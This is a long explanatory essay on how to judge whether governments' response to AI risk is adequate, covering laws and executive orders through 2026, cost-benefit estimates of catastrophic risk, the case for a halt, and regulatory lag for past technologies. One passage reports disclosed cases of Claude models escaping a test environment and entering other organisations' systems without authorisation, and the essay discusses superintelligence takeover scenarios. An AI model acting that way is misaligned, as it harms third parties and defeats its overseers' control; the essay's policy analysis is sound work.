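# Criteria for judging whether government response to AI risk is adequate

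## The government record since 2022 and what it means to call it adequate

Artificial intelligence became a standing concern of governments after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and computer code on request. In the four years since, governments have passed laws, founded testing institutes, held summits and made agreements with the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that run on them. The dangers include people using the models to hack or to make weapons, and models acting in ways their makers did not intend and may not be able to stop. Optimists and pessimists mostly look at the same events, but optimists think the government response to these dangers is adequate or on course to become so, and pessimists think it is not.

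### First reactions and first laws

Italy's data protection authority acted first. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, it used the European Union's existing general privacy regulation to block the chatbot for about a month in the spring of 2023. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that April and brought them into force on 15 August 2023. It could work quickly because it had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and video. Companies whose public chatbots could sway opinion must undergo a security assessment and keep the output within the state's limits on content, and since September 2025 they must also label what their systems generate. China's rules were early and binding, but they deal mainly with what a model may say to the public, and much less with a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon.

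In the United States, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that examines advanced models. The two institutes differ considerably in funding and staff. The American institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. By mid-2026 it had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had added three more developers, including Microsoft.

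Agreement among governments did not last. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments and the public institutes agreed to cooperate. But at the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) recounts this in its comparison of seven countries and the European Union.

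The European Union has gone furthest in statute. Its AI Act began as a draft in April 2021 with no provisions for general-purpose models; legislators wrote a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties arrive in stages:

- From February 2025, bans on certain practices applied.
- From August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model had to document it and pass information to the firms that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, among them to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into that class by presumption if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
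- In 2026 the Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which put back several duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that takes in software for screening job applicants.

The 2026 delay is a retreat for people assessed by high-risk systems, but the duties on frontier models had by then been in effect for about a year. Duties in effect are not necessarily enforced, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Act's operation still depends on unfinished technical standards and on the capacity of authorities in Brussels and the member states.

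Other governments' measures vary in strength. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act lets officials issue guidance, request information and publish their findings, but does not let them penalise private companies. The United Kingdom, which hosted the first AI safety summit, leaves AI to its existing sector regulators.

### The United States since January 2025

When President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order and replaced it with one aimed at American leadership and removing barriers to AI development. His administration published an AI Action Plan of more than 90 measures in July 2025. For about a year and a half, then, federal policy on the dangers of frontier AI consisted of voluntary testing and standards, and whatever existing agencies could do under older laws.

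That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic warned that its new model Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs officials to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary for developers, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

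Within two weeks the administration was acting as if it had one. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. In July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

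The formal review framework arrived in early August. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish the text, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders could not learn which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when the legal site Lawfare ran Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. That description fits the events of June better than it fits the order. Because the arrangement is voluntary on paper but compulsory in at least some cases, two careful people could classify it differently.

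On 29 September, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a second voluntary instrument, a two-page White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. On the same day he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of an era.

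The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies have now pledged that by 31 December 2026 they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are due to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and, if possible, to hold the first meeting of the board committee by then. These pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

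### State laws and federal bills

Binding American law on frontier AI comes from the states. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it requires an annual independent audit of large developers, but the audits begin only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier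 AI*, July 2026).

Congress has debated frontier AI at length but enacted no law on it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. That month, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as running into political intransigence. The House then had four legislative days left before the midterm campaign. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that the stalled proposals included a bipartisan bill requiring developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It added that legislating is harder because AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection,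 so responsibility is split among committees that seldom act together.

The proposals grew more concrete after the election. On 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan that became a discussion draft two weeks later. By 4 December there were three serious frontier AI bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

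| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
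| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI require limits on how fast a company's models gain capability. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

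### What governments have not done

The gaps are as much a part of the record as the laws. As of 6 December 2026:

- The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, and no comprehensive federal AI statute of any kind.
- No American law compels a frontier developer to submit to an outside safety audit before 2028.
- The public has no official text of the American pre-release review, so nobody outside it can check whether the government or the companies follow it.
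- No treaty limits how capable a frontier model may become, or sets conditions that a developer anywhere must meet before training one.

Some of these omissions are deliberate, such as the exclusion of licensing from Executive Order 14409. People who think early rules do more harm than good would count that choice in the government's favour. A critic who calls the response inadequate because a measure is missing needs a reason to think that measure is necessary.

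### Adequacy as a comparison

Calling the government response to AI risk adequate means judging a record against a standard and reaching a verdict. The record is what governments have done and left undone since November 2022. Studying it more closely cannot settle the verdict by itself, because the same record can meet one standard and fall short of another. A fire brigade with ten staff and one engine, for example, may be adequate for a village but far too small for an oil refinery. Much of the argument about AI policy goes wrong because people announce a verdict and point to the record without stating their standard.

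They can also disagree about the record itself, because it can be measured at several points. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, distinguishes three. Inputs are the rules a government adopts and the resources it commits. Behaviour is what the regulated firms do in response. Outcomes are changes in the problem the rules were meant to solve. For the September accord, the signed text, with its four layers of control, is an input. Behaviour includes whether all six companies have an outside auditor under contract on 31 December. An outcome would be fewer cases like the four Anthropic has disclosed. Mascellino reports that in those cases Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

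Coglianese holds that outcome indicators are nearly always the best. They are also the slowest to arrive and the hardest to interpret. If reported break-ins fall in 2027, the auditing may have worked, companies may have built better test environments for unrelated reasons, or they may have disclosed less. For the gravest dangers, success means that something does not happen, so there may be no outcome to observe until it is too late to use the information. Most discussion of AI policy therefore relies on inputs, with some evidence on behaviour. Even the detailed comparison by Prabhakar and colleagues covers what policies provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement or results.

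A verdict also depends on whether it concerns the level of the response, meaning how good it is today, or its trajectory, meaning where it is heading as AI grows more capable. (Level in this sense is unrelated to Coglianese's levels of measurement.) The two can differ widely, as the American case shows. On level, Congress has passed no law on AI risk as of December 2026. The trajectory since January 2025 runs from a revoked order, through a secret and nominally voluntary review, to draft legislation that would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues can therefore consistently welcome the new bills as "an immensely positive sign" and, in the same article, call 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI.

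However, a government's response can improve every year and still fall further behind if AI models improve faster than the means of controlling them. Anyone who is optimistic because the response is improving therefore needs to estimate both how fast the technology is advancing and how fast governments are responding.

### Why no agreed measure exists

AI governance has no agreed definition of regulatory adequacy and no common metric for whether a law has made models safer or reduced harm. The well-known international indices mostly count things such as laws passed, strategies published and institutions founded, so the common claim that governance is falling behind capability has no standard unit of measurement. One reason for these gaps is that few of the rules are old enough for anyone to evaluate their results. Another is that governments have different priorities. European legislators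 put more weight on rights, American administrations on innovation and the Chinese leadership on state control, so each would define adequacy differently. Measuring whether regulation works is also politically difficult because it means evaluating whether regulators are doing their jobs.

Banking shows what an agreed measure looks like. "Banks should be safe" is as vague an aim as "AI should be safe". Under the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank capital, supervisors turn it into a ratio:

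capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Capital here is mainly the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Risk-weighting means that riskier assets count for more. A bank with $100 billion of ordinary business loans, weighted at 100%, and $50 billion of government bonds, weighted at zero, has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It needs at least $8 billion of capital, so $7 billion would not meet the requirement. Different auditors can check the figure and should reach nearly the same result, and a supervisor knows when to step in.

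The ratio works because bankers have long records of how often loans go bad and a fair idea of what a bank failure looks like. Nobody has comparable data for frontier AI. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations is a number an auditor could check, but it only sorts models into those with heavier and lighter duties, and a model on either side may be safe or unsafe. Closer equivalents to the ratio would be the rate of incidents per hour of use, the harm from incidents weighted by severity, the time a regulator takes to open an investigation, or its technical staff per company supervised. No government has adopted a set of these as its test of adequacy.

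Nor would a number end the argument. Several banks that collapsed in the crisis of 2008 had reported capital above the required minimum, and the supervisors afterwards rewrote the rules. What the Basel ratio did provide was a shared object to argue about, with a known way of being wrong. In AI policy people still choose their own standard, and five are in common use:

- Measured against the size of the risk, a response is adequate if the effort matches the probability of a catastrophe and the damage it would do.
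- Measured against past technologies, it is adequate if governments have acted at least as fast and as firmly as they did over earlier dangerous inventions.
- Measured against expert advice, it is adequate if governments have carried out what people with knowledge of the technology recommended.
- Measured against the means of the state, it is adequate if governments have made good use of the staff, money, legal powers and information within their reach.
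- Measured against the evidence of harm and the cost of overreacting, it is adequate if the rules answer to damage that someone has demonstrated and do not cost more than they save.

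## Measuring the response against the size of the risk

Flood engineers match effort to expected harm, meaning probability multiplied by damage. The Dutch build their sea dikes to withstand a tide expected once in 10,000 years. Before Hurricane Katrina, most dikes in New Orleans could withstand only a flood expected once in 30 years, according to a chapter on insurance in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A critic could call the New Orleans dikes inadequate without knowing what other cities had done or what local engineers had advised.

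American agencies make similar comparisons for car safety and air quality, and executive orders since the Reagan administration have required them to weigh costs and benefits before issuing major regulations. They have seldom done so for catastrophes, which Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, attributes mainly to procedure and only secondarily to cost-benefit analysis itself. Agencies analyse the rules they propose, so if no agency proposes a rule on frontier AI, no official has to make the comparison, and academics have made it instead.

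### What it is worth to remove a 1% risk

The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum policymakers use to value preventing one expected death. Economists estimate it from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, from their spending on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or from surveys. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. American agencies use figures close to that. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the Department of Transportation's 2021 figure as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

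If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next twenty years, each American faces a 1% risk of death from it. Removing that risk is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Over twenty years, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, or nearly 6% of American output per head (about $86,000). For 340 million Americans, the total is $1.7 trillion a year. This includes only the deaths of Americans now alive, leaving out foreigners, future generations and any catastrophe that people survive.

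The $5,000 is the most that Americans should pay to remove the entire risk. If the best available programme removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth at most $500 a year. To turn a risk estimate into a budget, governments need to know how much a given amount of spending or regulation lowers the risk, and nobody has good data on that for frontier AI.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built a fuller version of the calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines people who divide their income between consumption and lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a set period. Each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, and part of the risk remains however much people spend. They should keep adding to safety spending until another dollar would buy less in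 expected future life than it costs in present consumption. The best level then satisfies this condition:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk itself. The last term, v, is the value of the rest of a person's life measured in years of average consumption, about 180 for a life worth $10 million. Jones first tries cautious values, 0.01 × 1% × 180, and gets 1.8% of income. He then solves the model in full with these assumptions:

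| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Part of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
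| Weight on future generations | None | None |

At the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of the present population. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put that 1% at more than $310 billion a year and called the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

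In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero. In these runs, the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With everything else at the baseline, lowering the initial risk to 0.1% reduces the best amount to zero.

The annual percentages also look too high when checked against the baseline figures. Spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, which is worth $50,000 per person (0.5% × $10 million). But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person, more than anyone should pay for that benefit. The condition seems to compare v, the value of a whole remaining life, with only one year's spending, although people in the model pay every year for a decade.

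When all ten years are counted, the baseline no longer supports any spending, because even the first and most productive dollars would return about 40 cents each. The baseline rests on the very pessimistic assumption that spending a full year of American output, some $31 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. If a tenth of that sum had the same effect, spending 1% of GDP a year would be a good bargain, because each American would pay $8,600 over ten years for a reduction in risk worth $25,000. So the claim that 1% is justified may well be right, but it depends much more on how effective the spending is than the published percentages suggest.

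Jones took the idea for the model from Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The pandemic is also evidence of what people will give up once deaths have begun, and it is harder to persuade them to pay in advance to reduce a danger that many of them doubt.

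### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley ask whether measures that the American government could buy are worth the price. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war over the next hundred years. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

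They put the cost of a suite of preventive measures at less than $400 billion over the decade and judge that it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which for 330 million people means 181,500 expected deaths prevented.
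- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and they discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes even with assumptions chosen to make passing hard. The two think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

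Very little of this money is for AI, however. Nearly all of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs would go to pandemic defences, including about $120 billion for a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, or $1 billion a year. It is therefore a misreading to cite the $400 billion as the cost of an adequate response to AI.

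The reduction of 0.1 points is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most conservative assumptions, the benefits would still cover the package's cost if the true reduction were 0.06 points. Their 0.1-point estimate is more than twenty times the reduction in Jones's baseline, where $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, though the two calculations cover different sets of dangers.

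Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this is a poor basis for public policy. Many voters do not believe that the absence of future people is a great moral loss, and a government that did believe it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk. The case for the package also does not depend on this argument, because about 80% of the years of life that Americans would gain from averting a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

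Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also limits spending, because governments would fund the most useful measures first and later ones overlap with them. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. A government that followed this method would spend much more than governments do now, but would stop well before it used up the economy's resources.

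### The sum for a sceptic

The result does not depend on believing that the risk is as high as 1%. In one forecasting study, a group sceptical of the danger put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. If everyone dies in such a catastrophe, the same method gives:

0.12% × $10 million = $12,000 per person

$12,000 × 340 million people ÷ 75 years ≈ $54 billion a year

This figure is the value of removing the whole risk. If spending could remove a tenth of the risk, the United States should be willing to pay up to $5.4 billion a year.

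That figure is generous because much of the danger lies decades away. Many Americans now alive will have died of something else by then, and agencies normally discount distant benefits. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* works through a similar case with discounting. It uses a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, as estimated by superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. With a life valued at $7 million and a discount rate of 3%, lowering that risk by a hundredth of its current level is worth $10.5 billion to the United States. Without discounting, the figure would be about ten times as high. The post assumes that all the deaths fall at the end of the period, which maximizes the effect of discounting. On the same assumption, the sceptic's $5.4 billion a year would fall to roughly half a billion.

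### Running the sum backwards

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and legal scholar, turned the calculation round in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He took what a government already spends and worked out how small the risk would have to be for that spending to match the expected loss:

implied annual probability = annual spending ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens

Posner's example, which he repeated in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, was a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which would equal the expected annual loss if the probability of such an attack were 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner did not know the true probability but thought that figure was too low.

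For AI, the loss of 340 million lives at $10 million each is $3.4 quadrillion. Take $100 million as a round figure for yearly spending; Shulman and Thornley put the whole world's spending on catastrophic risk from AI below that when they wrote. Then:

$100 million ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in 100 million

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% over 75 years is about 1,600 in 100 million a year, more than 500 times the risk at which spending at that level would match the expected loss.

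Posner himself warned against treating the ratio as a budget, because it compares total spending with total risk, when what matters is how much additional spending would reduce the risk. Suppose that $2 billion has already lowered the annual chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The remaining expected loss is still $100 billion a year, but further spending may not reduce it.

Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, expresses the objection algebraically. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by *a*% of its current level, the right ratio of spending to loss is *a* × probability. Posner's shortcut is exact only when *a* equals 1, so that doubling the spending halves the risk. If *a* is only 0.1, the sceptics' estimate of the risk from AI implies a ratio of about 160 in 100 million, which is still some fifty times the actual ratio of 3 in 100 million. Spending of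 $100 million would be enough only if *a* were below about 0.002, meaning that doubling it would lower the risk by less than a fifth of one per cent. One could believe that, but it is a strong claim about how little further effort would achieve.

The result also depends on which spending one counts. When Posner presented the bioterrorism example in a talk, the American magazine Reason recalculated it using a broader measure of relevant spending. The implied probability rose from 1 in 500,000 to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and it was no longer obvious that the government was spending too little. An optimist could do the same for AI by including the safety work that companies pay for, or public spending on cyber defence and vaccines, which would limit the damage if someone misused a model. Even $10 billion a year would imply an annual risk of only 3 in a million, about a fifth of the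 sceptics' estimate, though it would be enough if *a* were 0.1.

### Where simple multiplication fails

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, such as the extra danger in a construction job. Parson notes that it stays roughly constant only up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The sceptics' 0.12% is just past that limit, and a 1% risk is well past it. At a risk of 50%, the method would value removing the risk at $5 million per person, which hardly anyone could pay. In Jones's baseline, a linear approximation makes the same error and gives spending of 40% of GDP. The exact solution gives 15.8%, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people grow poorer.

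A similar problem arises when analysts assess each catastrophe separately. Economists Martin and Pindyck argue in *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) that how much people should give up to avert one disaster depends on the other disasters they face. Someone who would give up 6% of income to remove the risk from AI, 6% for pandemics and 6% for nuclear war may not be willing to give up 18% for all three. A programme can therefore fail the test as a whole even if each part passes when assessed separately.

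### Guesswork, money and rules

Unlike the risk of traffic deaths, the risk of human extinction can't be estimated by counting past cases. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That is roughly 40 to 80 times the sceptics' figure. Shulman and Thornley concede that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

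Posner's analysis of a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, shows why calculations built on numbers like these need caution. Physicists had considered a remote chance that the accelerator's collisions would create a form of matter able to convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner guessed an annual probability of 1 in 10 million and valued the research at $250 million a year, and with those figures the accelerator failed the cost-benefit test. Parson showed that other estimates from the physicists' own assessments could reverse this result, reducing the expected cost of destroying the Earth over the machine's lifetime from $500 million to $10 million, or even to $10,000.

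The accelerator's costs and benefits were close together, so a modest change in a guess could reverse the decision. With AI, the gap between $100 million and the sceptics' ceiling of $54 billion is so wide that large errors in the probability don't change the conclusion, though a different guess about how well spending works can still reverse it.

Public spending may also be the wrong thing to measure. Parson observed that reducing the risk of bioterrorism is not mainly a matter of spending, and that Posner dropped his own framework when he recommended police powers and controls on research. The same is true of much AI policy. Forbidding the release of a dangerous model would cost the Treasury very little, but the company would lose revenue and its customers would lose the use of the product. A fair account of effort has to include those losses. It would treat the European Union's duties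 on frontier models, or the reporting laws in California and New York, as a larger effort than their small share of public budgets suggests. A large budget can also do little for safety if it goes to research that mostly makes models more capable.

Posner pointed out that crash programmes cost more than gradual ones because people and equipment have to move quickly from other work. A government that accepts the 1% figure would waste much of the money if it tried to spend $310 billion in the first year. This is a reason to start early and expand gradually, and it makes a small budget easier to defend in 2023 than in 2026.

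So the proportional standard can show whether the effort is roughly the right size, but it is little help in choosing between measures. To use it to decide whether independent organisations or government evaluators should test the models, a senator would first need an estimate of how much each arrangement would lower the risk.

### The view that only a halt is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagree that effort should rise gradually with the risk. They argue that artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would very probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods, because it would pursue goals that nobody had chosen and destroy humanity on purpose or as a side effect. If they are right, audits, reporting duties and research grants hardly reduce the risk, and governments must stop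 everyone from building such a system. Strict rules in one country would not protect even the people who live there, because a single company or country that carried on would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

The book's website spells out what would pass this test in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its main terms are:

- Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for its heavier duties.
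- Developers would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new international agency before starting, and the agency could order a pause.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site open to inspectors.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, has proposed an agreement with the same aim. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes sanctions against states that try to build superintelligence. It also allows narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities involved if other methods fail.

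Governments fall far short of this standard. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, also on the book's website, that by August 2025 governments had yet to muster "anything approaching a serious response". The voluntary American measures since then would not change their verdict. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the standard, because it could slow the models' progress, but it is still a draft and in only one country.

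The argument is sound if its premises hold, but it needs two strong ones. The first is that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. A person who puts the risk at 1% has good reason to pay for safety, but would have to weigh a halt against the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. Jones has asked in separate work how much risk those benefits could justify. The second premise is that lesser measures barely reduce the risk. If audits or better training methods could cut it from 90% to 80%, the gain would be enormous, and scoring those measures at zero would be a mistake.

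Nobody knows how well a halt would work, either. The draft treaty's numerical limits are acknowledged guesses, and the agency can change them because better methods could make a smaller training run dangerous. A state might hide a data centre, and an attack on one could start a war. These risks belong in the calculation too, although someone who thinks extinction is the likely alternative will accept a lot of risk.

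The threshold has a practical weakness as a measure of governments, because they can only pass or fail. A country with no AI policy and a country with strict licensing both fail. The draft treaty's notes advise governments against smaller first steps, saying that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. But they also say that a team at MIRI is working on proposals for states that want to keep the option of stopping later. This suggests that someone who holds the view could more usefully ask whether a new law makes a halt easier. A register of large chip clusters would, and so would inspectors with legal access to them, while a voluntary promise to hire an auditor would help much less.

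### The verdict

The government response is inadequate for the size of the risk, although the proportional and threshold versions of this criterion support that conclusion with different degrees of certainty. It follows directly from the threshold version, because no government has halted frontier development and no treaty requires one to. Anyone who accepts its premises should be pessimistic, and larger budgets or more testing should not change that unless development is halted.

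By the proportional standard, spending of $100 million a year is too low under a wide range of beliefs. Even on the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12% risk, if money or rules could remove a tenth of that risk, a proportionate budget would be about fifty times larger without discounting and about five times larger with the heaviest discounting. Someone who expects the same effectiveness and doesn't discount would need to put the risk by 2100 below about 1 in 45,000 to consider $100 million proportionate. An optimist could argue more convincingly that governments do not yet know how to turn more effort into less risk. That would justify a small budget for now, but only if governments were working hard to find out what reduces the risk.

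## Measuring the response against how past technologies were treated

People who think no estimate of AI risk is reliable enough to support a verdict can instead compare how governments have responded to AI with how they responded to past technologies. The test is whether they have acted on AI at least as fast and as firmly as they did on aeroplanes, medicines or the atom bomb. Legislators have never kept up with a new technology, so on this view it is unfair to judge them against an ideal that no government has reached. The usual measure is regulatory lag, the time between a technology's arrival, or its first serious harm, and the rules that address it. Scholars have no standard way to calculate this lag, so anyone making the comparison has to choose which dates to use.

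### How long earlier rules took

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, but Congress passed no law on the safety of civil flying for more than 22 years. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes bills that failed because of indifference, suspicion and ineptness, committees that would not give up jurisdiction, and defenders of states' rights who feared federal control. By 1925 the United States was one of the few nations with no national policy on civil aviation.

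Much of the pressure for a law came from business. The young airlines had no liability insurance and faced a sceptical public, and companies pushed the government to set safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short history from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. By the end of the year, officials had issued regulations requiring licences for pilots, mechanics and aircraft in interstate trade.

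With medicines, Congress acted only after people died. A bill to replace the outdated Food and Drugs Act of 1906 sat in Congress for five years. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold an untested liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. According to the FDA, the American drug regulator, more than 100 people died, many of them children, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938. The disaster pushed the bill through Congress, though legislators had already settled most of their disagreements before the deaths, as Ballentine (1981) points out in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

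Federal safety standards took far longer for cars. An American company was selling cars by 1896, and within a few years states were registering them and setting speed limits. But Congress did not provide for safety standards for the cars themselves until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads.

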